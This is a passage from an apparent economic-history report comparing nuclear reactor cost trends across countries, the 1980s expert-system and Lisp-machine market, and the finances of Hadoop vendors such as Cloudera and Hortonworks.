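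*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) shows that costs in seven countries with the same 58% of the world's reactors fell rapidly at first, then began to rise rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s. The measured trend therefore depends on the starting date. A history of nuclear power should include the early fall, but the later record is a better guide to the cost of large reactors. Customers paid only about half of the estimated cost of the turnkey plants, so using those prices as costs leaves out the manufacturers' losses and makes construction look cheaper than it was.

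Koomey and colleagues point out that even in Lovering's data, South Korea is the only country where costs fell in the modern era. Costs there have reportedly fallen 50% since 1971, but the figures came from the Korean utility and nobody has independently audited them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that Lovering's paper gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places. They suspect that it includes estimates for some unfinished plants.

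The French figures are also disputed. According to Koomey and colleagues, the audit court left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, which would raise the overnight cost of the French programme from €73 billion to €83 billion. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque relied on the same audit. Omitting these costs would make the whole programme look cheaper, but it would hide an increase over time only if more of them belonged to the later reactors.

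The critics also wanted to include interest, since utilities have to pay it. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that interest depends on each country's economy and financing arrangements, and that these differences would obscure any trend in the cost of construction itself. They accused the critics of confusing cost trends with overruns, the amounts by which plants exceed their budgets.

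A cost overrun is different from a rise in cost from one plant to the next. If a builder budgets $2 billion for one plant and spends $3 billion, then budgets $1.6 billion for the next and spends $2.4 billion, both have overruns of 50%, but the second plant cost a fifth less. Gilbert and colleagues report an average overrun of 117% for reactors, compared with 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar plants. These overruns give investors good reason to be wary, but they are weak evidence about whether costs fall as builders gain experience.

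The critics have a stronger case about interest. Overnight cost, which excludes interest, helps show whether builders became more efficient, but it captures only some of the benefit of finishing quickly, which is part of efficiency. Construction times grew longer in the United States and France, so including interest makes the cost increase there larger.

### Site labour and redesign

Eash-Gates and colleagues tested a common explanation for rising American costs, that utilities kept ordering different designs. They examined the four standard reactor designs with the most capacity in the United States. Costs rose for all four as utilities built more of them, and the first plant was the cheapest for three of them. Repeating a reactor model was therefore not enough to bring costs down. Plants with the same reactor still differed in much of their other construction, so the finding doesn't rule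 out benefits from standardisation.

One study divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. The reactor design had not changed. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, rather than the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself. A government cost database from the time lists reasons for the rise in indirect costs, including new regulations, repeated redesign, work that crews had to redo, and low morale.

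The study then examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, in more detail. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by 50%. Productivity in the construction industry as a whole fell by only about 14%. If a worker earning $40 an hour slows from half a cubic metre of concrete per hour to a quarter, the labour cost rises from $80 to $160 per cubic metre, even if the design stays the same. Craft workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because poor management left crews waiting for tools or materials and getting in each other's way.

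After 1987, costs rose mainly because of a new design, Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. It uses natural air flow to cool the containment in an emergency, so operators have less to do. To let the air through, engineers separated the steel shell from the concrete around it. The steel then had to withstand pressure without the concrete's support, so engineers made it five times as thick.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in containment costs from 1976 to 2017 to research and development, including redesign. They attribute about another 30% to safety staff and inspections interrupting work on site, and the remaining 40% or so to other declines in on-site performance. These shares are rough because they depend on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change. The containment's direct costs were also only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The 30%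 for redesign looks low, given that most of the increase came after 1987 and the thicker shell was its largest cause. The new design also allowed cheaper steel and faster installation, and these savings may partly explain the low figure.

### How much was regulation?

Nordhaus argues in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, that American costs rose in two jumps, each after a major change in the rules. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that a new environmental law applied in full to reactor licensing. Licensing stopped for about two years, and reactors finished under the new rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. The second jump followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Reactors under construction at the time that opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

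New rules are especially expensive when they take effect during construction, because crews may have to remove finished work and redo it. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a 2026 review published by the American Enterprise Institute, calls this the best-documented cause of rising American costs.

But the timing fits other explanations too. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) describes a 1974 official report that attributed rising costs to licensing delays and new standards, but also to late equipment, inflation, a shortage of skilled workers and falling productivity. Many of these problems also affected large coal plants. By September 1974, utilities had also postponed 70 reactors, mainly because they expected less demand or were short of money, so some of the delay in the following years was their own choice.

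Costs also rose in France, where regulation was stable. Grubler thinks safety improvements played only a small part. EDF wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted to supply more of the parts, and the atomic energy commission wanted a French design in place of the American one. The last series, which was entirely French, was the most expensive. Nordhaus puts more weight on safety and notes that France's newest design, the EPR, has two containment systems and four independent backup cooling systems.

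Regulation was probably a major cause of the American increase, especially after 1979. The 30% that Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute to safety interruptions may understate its role, since safety rules can also lead to redesign and poor morale. They acknowledge that they could not fully separate these effects. But regulation does not explain why crews lacked tools, or why French costs rose under steadier rules.

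### Vogtle

The two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, are the only ones that American companies have both started and finished this century. The original cost estimate was $14 billion. By 2020 it had reached $25 billion, and *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality* gives a final cost of $35 billion and a construction time of 11 years. That is about $15,000 per kilowatt. For the first reactor, Pielke quotes a figure closer to $10,000, which probably leaves out interest.

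Vogtle's builders used large prefabricated modules, which they expected to save labour on site. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that steel work at Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina was three to four times slower than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete work was eight to thirteen times slower. Gaps in workers' skills and extra quality checks on the modules may have contributed.

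Vogtle's reactors were the first AP1000s in the country, so their cost is weak evidence of what a tenth would cost. The US Department of Energy has estimated that the first unit of an advanced design would cost about $6,200 per kilowatt if the project went well, and that later units might need to cost about $3,600 per kilowatt for utilities to build them in large numbers. It thinks reaching that lower cost could take 10 to 20 reactors. That implies a learning rate of about 12% to 15%, which is higher than any of the assumptions that Eash-Gates and colleagues collected and far higher than any rate recorded in the United States.

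### China

China has the best recent record. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compiled construction costs from public sources and found that China's cost per kilowatt had halved by the early 2000s and has been roughly stable since. Chinese reactors usually take five or six years to build, about half as long as in France or the United States.

Liu and colleagues mainly credit domestic supply chains for keeping China's construction costs down. China began by importing foreign reactors, made simple parts at home, and gradually moved on to components such as reactor cores. Some Chinese parts, including tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. Steady regulation, cheap state finance and confidence about future demand also helped companies invest in factories and train workers.

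The improvement looks largest when measured from the earliest plants. Pielke compares about $5,180 per kilowatt for Daya Bay, which China began in 1987 with imported French technology, with about $1,300 for the newest units of China's own Hualong One design. But a country can save money by replacing expensive imports only once, and doing so is different from getting better at building the same plant. Since the early 2000s, China has built dozens of reactors without a clear further fall in cost, which implies a learning rate near zero. Builders may still have been learning, but the extra safety features China adopted after the 2011 Fukushima accident may have absorbed the savings.

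It is unclear how much of China's approach other countries can copy. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* names direct state finance, cheap construction labour and top-down policy as advantages the United States is unlikely to reproduce. Outsiders also cannot check many of the Chinese figures.

### Whether the technology or the programme was at fault

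The national records are too different for a single learning rate to describe nuclear power:

| Country | Change in construction cost per kilowatt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About tenfold rise from the 1960s to the 2000s | Liu and colleagues |
| France | At least a twofold rise | Liu and colleagues |
| France | About a 3.5-fold rise, including interest | Grubler |
| South Korea | Fall of about 50% since 1971, unaudited | Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus |
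| China | Fall of about 50% by the early 2000s, then stable | Liu and colleagues |

The most informative comparison is between France and the United States. France used Westinghouse designs for most of its programme, so the technology was nearly the same, but its costs rose far less. Pielke notes that costs for France's 900-megawatt reactors rose only modestly within the series, and rose more when EDF moved to more complex designs. Lovering and colleagues agree with their critics that cost trends depend heavily on national circumstances. "Negative learning" therefore describes particular national programmes better than it describes nuclear technology.

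The technology still makes learning difficult. A reactor is huge and complicated, thousands of people assemble it on site, and even a large programme builds only a few dozen. A solar panel factory can make more units than that in a day and correct a mistake in the next batch. Grubler also discusses the possibility that reactors become more complex as their use spreads, because operators discover new problems and engineers add equipment to deal with them. Even the good national records fall short of the 20% curve, on which the 64th unit costs about a quarter as much as the first. China's costs fell by half and then stopped falling.

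The speed of the American boom raised costs further. Utilities ordered dozens of large reactors before the first ones of that size had opened, which gave builders less chance to learn from finished plants than slower ordering would have. By the time the industry learned from the early plants how much large reactors cost, many others were already under construction and expensive to change.

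## Expert systems and Lisp machines in the 1980s

Sales of Lisp machines and expert-system software boomed in the mid-1980s, but the two businesses ran into trouble for different reasons. Lisp machines were computers that ran Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers, and many customers wanted them for building expert systems. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that the price of a machine from Symbolics, the market leader, fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Most makers of Lisp machines failed despite the falling prices.

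### How an expert system works

An expert system has a set of if-then rules, a store of facts, and a program called an inference engine that applies the rules to the facts. Programmers interview specialists to find out what the rules should be. For example, a simple system for checking computer orders might have three rules:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
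2. If the order has more circuit boards than slots, add a cabinet.
3. If the order has two cabinets but no cable between them, add a cable.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and eight circuit boards, in a cabinet with eight slots. At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. The controller is also a circuit board, which makes nine boards for eight slots, so rule 2 applies and the engine adds a second cabinet. Rule 3 then applies, and the engine adds a cable between the cabinets. No rule applies after that, so the engine stops. The programmer never wrote an instruction linking disk drives to these cables.

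This method, which works from facts to conclusions, is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts with a possible conclusion and looks for facts that would support it, which suits diagnosis. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, used backward chaining to advise doctors on antibiotics. One of its rules listed four conditions, including meningitis and serious burns, that together pointed to a particular bacterium. Its recommendations were about as accurate as a physician's.

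MYCIN's builders found that they could remove its medical rules and use the remaining engine, called a shell, for other subjects. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two Californian companies with founders from Stanford, sold shells to businesses, which then had to supply their own rules.

### Why Lisp had its own computers

A programmer who is still interviewing the expert can't yet know what the finished system will need. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes the usual solution as "exploratory programming", in which the programmer works out what the program should do while writing it. Lisp suits this style because it stores both programs and data as lists, which can grow while the program runs.

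This flexibility takes a lot of memory and computing power. In the 1970s, many AI researchers used the PDP-10, a shared computer whose Lisp stored memory addresses as 18-bit numbers. A program could therefore refer to only 2^18, or about 262,000, locations, which was too few for large expert systems (Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, *Symbolics, Inc*).

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a computer for Lisp. Its hardware labelled each piece of data by type, such as number or list, and later versions had special instructions for recovering unused memory. A factorial program took up 160 bits on an early MIT machine and 576 on the PDP-10. Each user had their own computer, with a mouse and windows, and could pause a program, correct it and resume it. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics, claimed that its machines made Lisp programmers ten times as productive. He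 had an interest in saying so, but even critics of the company praised its technology.

People from the MIT laboratory founded Symbolics and a smaller rival, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), in 1980. Some of the best-known shells, including IntelliCorp's KEE, first ran on Lisp machines, so interest in expert systems helped sell the hardware.

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

XCON, the most famous commercial expert system, did a much larger version of the job in the example above. Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers that customers could assemble from a huge range of parts, and a typical system contained about 90 components. Some were easy to forget, such as the fillers that carried signals through empty slots, but the computer would not work without them. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began working with Digital in 1978 on the program, which he called R1, to complete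 and check customers' orders.

XCON went into use in 1981. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* says that for several years it was the only commercial expert system by which companies could judge the technology. It eventually configured almost every computer Digital sold, and Time put the savings at $25 million a year. It is unclear whether that figure allows for the cost of the staff who maintained the rules.

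XCON had more than 10,000 rules to maintain, according to *XCON*, an unsigned slide presentation. The source is weak, but even a figure in the thousands would have made XCON exceptional. An analyst who followed the industry at the time recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that a good shell could comfortably handle hundreds of rules and that few systems had thousands.

An engineer who helped move XCON from Carnegie Mellon to Digital describes its upkeep in a comment on the same article. McDermott would visit, learn new rules from an expert and add them. The program would then go into an endless loop, and the team would spend hours finding the cause, only to run into another loop.

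For example, suppose someone gives the three-rule system a fourth rule, which removes any cabinet less than a quarter full. The second cabinet has eight slots but holds only one board, so the engine removes it. The nine boards don't fit in the remaining cabinet, so rule 2 adds the second one again, and the engine never stops. Both rules are sensible, and the mistake appears only when they are used together. The number of pairs to check grows from 3 with three rules to about 50 million with 10,000. In most pairs the rules don't affect each other, but somebody has to find the pairs where they do.

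Digital's programmers controlled the loops by making the rules run in a fixed order. The engineer points out that this gave up much of the promised benefit of having the engine choose the right rule itself. The programmers also handled some of the hardest parts of the job in ordinary Lisp code instead of rules.

XCON still showed that a large expert system could be worth its cost. But Digital was an unusually suitable customer. It had its own programmers, and its problem had clear right answers because Digital had designed the parts. A bank or hospital had less reason to expect similar savings.

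### Sales at Symbolics, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp

Symbolics sold its first machine in 1981, and its revenue passed $100 million within five years. The Symbolics figures below come from Graylin and colleagues, and those for the two software companies from Phillips.

| Company | Year | Products | Services | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | Fiscal 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
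| Symbolics | Fiscal 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| Symbolics | Fiscal 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |
| Teknowledge | 1988 | – | – | $14 million |
| IntelliCorp | 1989 | – | – | $22 million |

A magazine article from May 1988, which Horton (1988), in *Re: Symbolics stock*, reprinted online, also gives Symbolics' fiscal 1987 sales as $104 million. The company lost more than $25 million that year and another $7.2 million in the first half of fiscal 1988. Its product sales fell by 45% in two years, while its income from services such as training and consulting doubled. (The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 was about 900 times Symbolics' revenue in fiscal 1986, before adjusting for inflation.)

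The software companies were much smaller. Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988. IntelliCorp made a profit of almost $1 million in 1989, its last profitable year.

Investors had expected far more from expert systems companies than they delivered. When Teknowledge went public in March 1986, buyers paid 81 times its annualised earnings. Palladian, which sold expert systems for financial planning, raised more than $20 million, but its annual revenue probably never exceeded about $3 million. Companies like Palladian mainly attracted investment rather than sales, whereas Symbolics had substantial sales.

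### Was it a billion-dollar industry?

Accounts of the period often say that AI became a billion-dollar industry in the 1980s, but some of the large figures were forecasts. Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*, reported an estimate from the research firm International Resource Development that sales of AI hardware, software and services would be $70 million in 1983 and reach $8 billion within ten years, which required growth of about 61% a year. By 1986, forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion.

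Phillips says actual revenue averaged around $400 million and warns that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year. It is unclear which year the $400 million describes. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) similarly notes that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller.

Estimates also differed in what they included. INPUT (1985), a market research firm, divided its AI forecast by application, with expert systems as one category. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter survey, was much narrower. It covered American sellers of tools for building expert systems and left out hardware. vLex's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the US Department of Commerce valued the whole AI market at $900 million by 1993.

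| What was counted | Year | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI hardware, software and services | 1983 | $70 million | Laws |
| Expert systems | 1985 | $74 million | Phillips |
| Lisp machines | 1986 | $200 million | Phillips |
| US expert-system tool companies, including their consulting | 1988 | $88 million | Cutter Information Corp. |
| US expert-system tool companies, including their consulting | 1989 | $105 million | Cutter Information Corp. |
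| The AI market | 1993 | $900 million | vLex |

Symbolics' revenue supports the estimate that the Lisp machine market was worth $200 million in 1986. The company had an estimated 58% of that market, which would be $116 million, very close to its reported revenue for that fiscal year.

The software figures are less certain. Cutter's editors wrote that they didn't believe any specific number in their survey was correct. To estimate the total, they assumed that consulting added 30% to tool sales, and they excluded established consulting firms, which they guessed earned more than $20 million from expert systems. The research firm Ovum's figures were about twice as high, but Cutter's editors suspected that Ovum had ignored discounts and bulk licences.

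Even a generous total falls well short of a billion dollars. Doubling Cutter's 1989 figure gives about $210 million. Adding $20 million for the consulting firms and $200 million for Lisp machines, a figure from a better year for hardware, brings the total to $430 million. Reaching a billion would probably require counting other kinds of AI or the ordinary computers that customers used to run it. Sun Microsystems, for example, said about 5% of its revenue came from the AI market. "Billion-dollar industry" may be fair for a broad definition of AI around 1990, but it overstates revenue from expert systems and Lisp machines by at least a factor of two.

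### Government and research buyers

A large part of this revenue came from buyers who did not need a commercial return. In Cutter's 1990 survey, defence and other government agencies accounted for 24% of expert-system use, education for 8% and corporate research for 5%. Their combined 37% slightly exceeded the 34% for manufacturing, the largest commercial sector. The sample was small. The survey also came after the government had begun to cut its spending, so these buyers' share may have been higher at the peak of the boom.

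Lisp machines probably depended on these buyers even more. Graylin and colleagues attribute many of Symbolics' sales to the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, which paid for expert-system projects and did not require cost-effective results. Dan Weinreb, one of the company's founders, disputes this in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, but agrees that many customers had money from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which cut its AI funding in the late 1980s.

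The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concludes that AI's growth depended largely on public investment, most of it from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. Some companies remained dependent on this funding. Carnegie Group, an expert-system company in Pittsburgh, lost 40% of its revenue when it lost its defence business in 1992.

Commercial sales could also be weaker evidence of demand than they looked. Digital, Ford, Boeing and Texas Instruments all bought shares in Carnegie Group, and such investors also paid it to build systems. In 1985 Ford put about $14 million into Inference, the maker of a shell called ART, through shares, development contracts and technology agreements. A company that pays for a custom system and owns part of the supplier may be paying to learn about the technology, so its spending doesn't show that ordinary customers will buy the product.

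### How general-purpose workstations overtook Lisp machines

By the late 1980s, customers no longer needed a Lisp machine to run Lisp. Weinreb explains that programmers had found ways to make it run well enough on ordinary hardware. Symbolics' machines were still better for running Lisp, but according to Graylin and colleagues, they cost $36,000 to $125,000 in 1988, compared with $14,000 for a basic Sun workstation. The Sun could also run a growing range of other software.

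Makers of specialised computers had to keep improving their machines to stay ahead of ordinary chips. If ordinary chips double in speed every eighteen months, an unimproved machine that starts out four times as fast loses its advantage in three years. Symbolics had to spread the cost of new designs over a much smaller market than general chip makers did. It also delivered one major generation of machines about two years late, during which ordinary chips doubling at that rate would have become 2.5 times as fast.

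Poor management added to Symbolics's problems. The company designed its own monitors and printers and signed long leases on buildings it turned out not to need. It filed for bankruptcy in 1993. But LMI had already filed for bankruptcy in 1987, and Texas Instruments, a far larger company with other businesses to support it, had dropped its Lisp machines in 1991. Better management might have helped Symbolics survive, perhaps by selling software, but it probably could not have saved the market for special hardware.

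Weinreb also describes Symbolics' failure to build a market among people who wanted to run programs written by others, which matters more for whether the technology could have been transformative. The company sold many machines to people who wrote Lisp programs, but it knew it had to reach these other users too, and that required outside companies to develop products for its machines. Weinreb recalls only one that did so exclusively, ICAD, which made computer-aided design software. By contrast, Sun's customers had a large and growing choice of programs, which made its machines more useful and gave developers another reason to write for them.

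### Why expert-system software stayed small

Expensive hardware was probably not the only obstacle to the spread of expert systems. Teknowledge stopped supporting Lisp at the end of 1985 and moved to C, a widely used programming language that ran on ordinary computers. It was the first major expert-system company to switch, but it still lost $10 million in 1988.

In the 1980s, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British businesses and found that American AI workstations had made little impact. Most companies used cheap shells on personal computers but built relatively simple systems. Avoiding Lisp machines saved them money but did not make it much easier to build an ambitious system.

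The main difficulty was that each customer needed its own rules, because businesses differ in their products and procedures. A spreadsheet company, by contrast, can sell the same program to a thousand businesses. Phillips describes how companies that hoped to sell expert-system shells as finished products ended up sending staff to help customers use them. In the second half of 1985, half of Teknowledge's sales came from services and a quarter from software. Consulting can be profitable, but doubling the work usually requires about twice as many people.

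Customers then had to connect the finished system to their other software. An insurer's expert system might need records from a database that could not exchange data with Lisp. The insurer's computing department would have to write a program to connect the two, but few of its staff would know Lisp, and Lisp programmers were expensive. Phillips concludes that companies put very few of the expert systems they built in the 1980s into regular use.

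That judgment may be too harsh, because by early 1990 Cutter's editors counted several hundred working systems of medium to large size and several thousand smaller ones. Some earned high returns for their users. American Express used ART to build a system that helped staff decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The first version had 520 rules, and the productivity savings alone gave the company an annual return of 45% to 67% on its investment. Inference, which sold ART, gained a famous customer, but its shell sales never grew rapidly. The reverse happened with the electronic medical records described earlier, which earned money for their sellers while some hospitals saw little benefit.

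Sales of expert-system software kept growing for a while after Lisp machines began to decline. According to Cutter, revenue at American tool companies rose 19% in 1989, and sales of shells for mainframes, the large central computers, doubled to $22 million. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, analysts at Ovum, had predicted a "second wave" in mainstream business computing, with growth of more than 30% a year well into the 1990s. Cutter's editors declared that the "AI winter", the slump in interest and funding, was over, and named Aion and AI Corp as the best-placed companies. The two merged in 1992, and by 1995 the combined company had moved into data storage and analysis.

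### Gill's follow-up survey

Grandon Gill's survey is the best evidence of what happened to expert systems after companies built them. Gill used a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, traced an important subset of them by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving.

If a third of the systems survived for five years, companies dropped about 20% of those remaining each year. Some of these losses would have happened anyway, because businesses also replace ordinary software when their needs change. But a system had to be fairly successful to appear in a catalogue of commercial applications, so the survival rate for all the systems that companies started was probably lower.

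Gill found that the systems had failed mainly for managerial reasons, not technical or economic ones. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, the company's priorities changed, or nobody managed the move from development to routine maintenance. This seems to contradict the engineers and analysts who blamed the failures on how hard the rules were to maintain.

The two explanations are compatible, however. A system can meet its targets when it is new and still depend on the one programmer who understands how its rules interact. If that programmer leaves, the company has a staffing problem, made much worse because the rules are hard for anyone else to change. Gill's findings are evidence against the idea that expert systems never worked, but weaker evidence that better managers could have kept most of them going cheaply.

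### Did the methods survive under other names?

Defenders of expert systems argue that the methods succeeded so well that people stopped calling them AI. This is partly true. Weinreb says rule-based systems are still widely used, and several of the original companies found narrower markets for them. Inference moved into software for customer-service centres. Neuron Data, which began with an expert-system shell for the Apple Macintosh, later sold software that let companies write their business policies as rules. Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company, eventually acquired Neuron Data.

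*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, many of which had cut the time a task took from days to hours or even seconds. But successes are more likely to be published, so these records do not show how common such systems were. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found that they used expert systems very little, and often for routine tasks.

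Separate expert-system products mostly disappeared, and ordinary business software took over some of their functions. General-purpose computers similarly replaced Lisp machines for running Lisp, though interest in the language also declined.

A rough calculation suggests that expert systems had a small effect on the economy, though weak sales of shells do not prove it. If each of the 440 published systems had saved $25 million a year, as XCON did, the total would have been $11 billion, or about 0.2% of the $6 trillion US economy of 1990. Thousands of smaller systems would add to that total, but few of the 440 are likely to have saved nearly as much as XCON, the industry's most celebrated success.

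## Hadoop and the big-data vendors of the 2010s

Customers who bought expert-system shells had to supply the rules themselves. The Hadoop vendors of the 2010s also sold software that did little until skilled staff had built something with it. Their revenue grew about as fast as Symbolics' had. None of the three main vendors, Cloudera, Hortonworks and MapR, is an independent public company today, but businesses now spend far more on analysing large data sets than they did at the height of the Hadoop boom.

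### How Hadoop works

In the early 2000s, a company with more data than one computer could handle usually bought a bigger, much more expensive one. Hadoop let it use many cheap computers instead. Datanami's *Hitting the Reset Button on Hadoop* (2019) recounts that Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella developed the software as part of a search engine, and that Yahoo later used it.

Hadoop's file system, HDFS, cuts each file into blocks, often of 128 megabytes, so a one-terabyte file becomes about 8,000 blocks. It normally keeps three copies of each block on different machines because cheap machines break. If each machine fails once in three years, a cluster of 1,000 will average almost one failure a day.

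To process the data, a programmer writes two short pieces of code, one for a "map" stage and one for a "reduce" stage. Suppose three machines each hold one line of a file, and the job is to count how often each word appears:

1. **Map.** Each machine reads its own line and writes down every word with the number 1. The machine that holds "the cat saw the dog" produces the-1, cat-1, saw-1, the-1, dog-1. The other two do the same for "the dog ran" and "a cat ran".
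2. **Shuffle.** Hadoop sends all the pairs for the same word to the same machine, so one machine receives the-1 three times.
3. **Reduce.** Each machine adds up the numbers for its words. The result is the-3, cat-2, dog-2, ran-2, saw-1 and a-1.

The same two pieces of code work on three lines of input or three billion. The machines read their own disks at the same time. A disk that reads 100 megabytes a second needs almost three hours to read a terabyte, but a hundred such disks can do it in under two minutes. If a machine fails partway through, Hadoop gives its share of the work to another machine with a copy of the same block.

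### Selling free software

Hadoop is free to download and use. According to Hortonworks' *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2016), the company gave its software away and earned money by selling support, usually on one-year subscriptions, along with consulting and training. The price of a subscription depended on the number of servers, the amount of data and the level of support, so a customer who kept adding servers paid more each year. Cloudera's subscriptions worked in much the same way but also covered some of its own paid software.

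The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Cloudera's *Form 10-K* (2019), Hortonworks' annual report and a later Hortonworks results announcement (2018). Cloudera's financial year ends on 31 January, so its figures cover periods ending a month after the years shown.

| Period | Hortonworks revenue | Hortonworks net loss | Cloudera revenue | Cloudera net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to April 2012 | 1.6 | 11.5 | – | – |
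| Year to April 2013 | 11.0 | 36.6 | – | – |
| May to December 2013 | 17.9 | 46.2 | – | – |
| 2014 | 46.0 | 177.4 | 109.1 | 135.4 |
| 2015 | 121.9 | 179.1 | 166.0 | 203.1 |
| 2016 | 184.5 | 251.7 | 272.5 | 158.4 |
| 2017 | 261.8 | 204.5 | 372.3 | 369.7 |
| 2018 | – | – | 479.9 | 192.6 |

Some of these numbers need adjusting before they can be compared across years. Cloudera's 2017 loss includes $181.5 million of staff share awards that it had to record all at once when it went public. Its 2018 revenue includes four weeks of sales from Hortonworks, after the two companies merged.

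Up to the end of 2017, Hortonworks took in about $645 million and lost about $907 million, so it spent $2.41 for every dollar of revenue. In 2017 it spent only 31 cents to deliver each dollar of support and services. Most of its other spending went on finding customers and developing software. In 2016 its sales and marketing cost $183.5 million, almost exactly as much as its revenue. The makers of turnkey reactors, whose losses look less severe, lost money on the plants themselves.

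Spending like that can make sense if customers stay. A vendor that pays $1 million to win a customer worth $500,000 a year in profit recovers its money in two years and profits after that. The Hadoop vendors were betting that companies would keep running Hadoop clusters long enough to make up for the early losses.

Investors were willing to bet on Hortonworks despite its losses. When the company filed to go public in 2014, its loss for the first nine months of the year was $88 million, up from $48 million in the same period of 2013, but Primack (2014), in *Hortonworks files for IPO*, advised readers not to dwell on it. Hortonworks emphasised gross billings, which are recognised revenue plus the growth in customers' advance payments. Its billings for 2014 were $87.1 million, nearly twice its revenue.

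The vendors avoided the dependence on consulting that had held back the expert-system companies. Services fell from 33% of Cloudera's revenue in its 2015 financial year to 15% in 2019. Customers were paying mainly for a standard product, so Cloudera could add customers without hiring consultants at the same rate.

MapR stayed private and did not publish its accounts. The Next Platform reports that the company had raised more than $280 million since 2009 and that its customers included Audi, Cisco and UnitedHealthcare.

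### A $50 billion forecast

In March 2014 Allied Market Research's *Hadoop Market is Expected to Reach $50.2 Billion, Globally, by 2020* predicted that the market would grow 58% a year from $2 billion in 2013. Hortonworks repeated the forecast to investors in its annual report. Another firm, Technavio, expected growth of more than 53% a year from 2015 to 2019. Such predictions became so common that SiliconANGLE (2016) acknowledged some readers might be bored of them.

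Forrester's *The Cloud Is Disrupting Hadoop* later estimated that companies would spend $800 million on Hadoop software and related services in 2017, far less than the figure of about $12.5 billion that Allied's growth rate implies for that year.

Allied also counted hardware, which accounts for some of the gap. But even if customers spent four dollars on machines for every dollar on software and services, Forrester's estimate would imply a market of only $4 billion. The vendors' accounts support Forrester. Cloudera and Hortonworks had combined revenue of $634 million in 2017, which would be a believable 79% of an $800 million market. (The forecasts for AI in the 1980s were too high by a similar factor.)

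Allied's projected growth rate looked possible in 2014. Hortonworks' revenue grew by 165% in 2015, nearly three times as fast as Allied expected the market to grow. It then grew by 51% in 2016 and 42% in 2017. Those are still excellent rates for a software company, but Allied's forecast compounded over seven years, so it depended on the early growth lasting.

### The merger and the bad spring of 2019

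Cloudera and Hortonworks announced in October 2018 that they would merge. *Cloudera, Hortonworks Stocks Soar as the Big-Data Rivals Announce a $5.2B Merger* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that the companies expected to save $125 million a year and to have more than $1 billion in revenue by the end of 2020. Their combined revenue over the previous year was $720 million.

The merger closed in January 2019, and within five months all three vendors' businesses were in trouble. MapR's chief executive warned in May that the company would shut down in mid-June unless it found a buyer or more money. A lender had pulled out after seeing MapR's first-quarter results. In June, Cloudera gave a disappointing forecast and announced that its chief executive was leaving, and its shares fell about 40%.

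Cloudera said that customers had put off purchases while they waited for a product that combined its software with Hortonworks'. The delays were serious because existing customers usually provided more than 90% of Cloudera's growth. The company also reported stronger competition from cloud companies. MapR had no merger, yet some of its customers postponed purchases in the same quarter. Cloud competition is therefore the better explanation for the trouble at both companies, though the merger probably made Cloudera's worse.

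Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought MapR's technology in August 2019. Cloudera recovered somewhat, with revenue of $794 million in the year to January 2020, according to StorageNewsletter, and about $870 million the year after, short of the promised $1 billion. Its recurring revenue grew by 24% in the year to January 2019 (Cloudera, 2019) but by only 11% the next year.

In 2021 the private-equity firms KKR and Clayton, Dubilier & Rice bought Cloudera for $5.3 billion, almost the same as the combined value of Cloudera and Hortonworks when they announced their merger. The price was also not far above the $4.1 billion at which investors had valued Cloudera alone in early 2014, according to insideHPC's *The Future of Open Source Big Data Platforms*. Cloudera still sells data software, but by the time of the sale investors no longer expected it to grow very fast.

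### Why customers moved to the cloud

HDFS keeps data on the same machines that process it. That was a good design when networks were slow, but it means a company can't switch off idle machines without losing access to its data.

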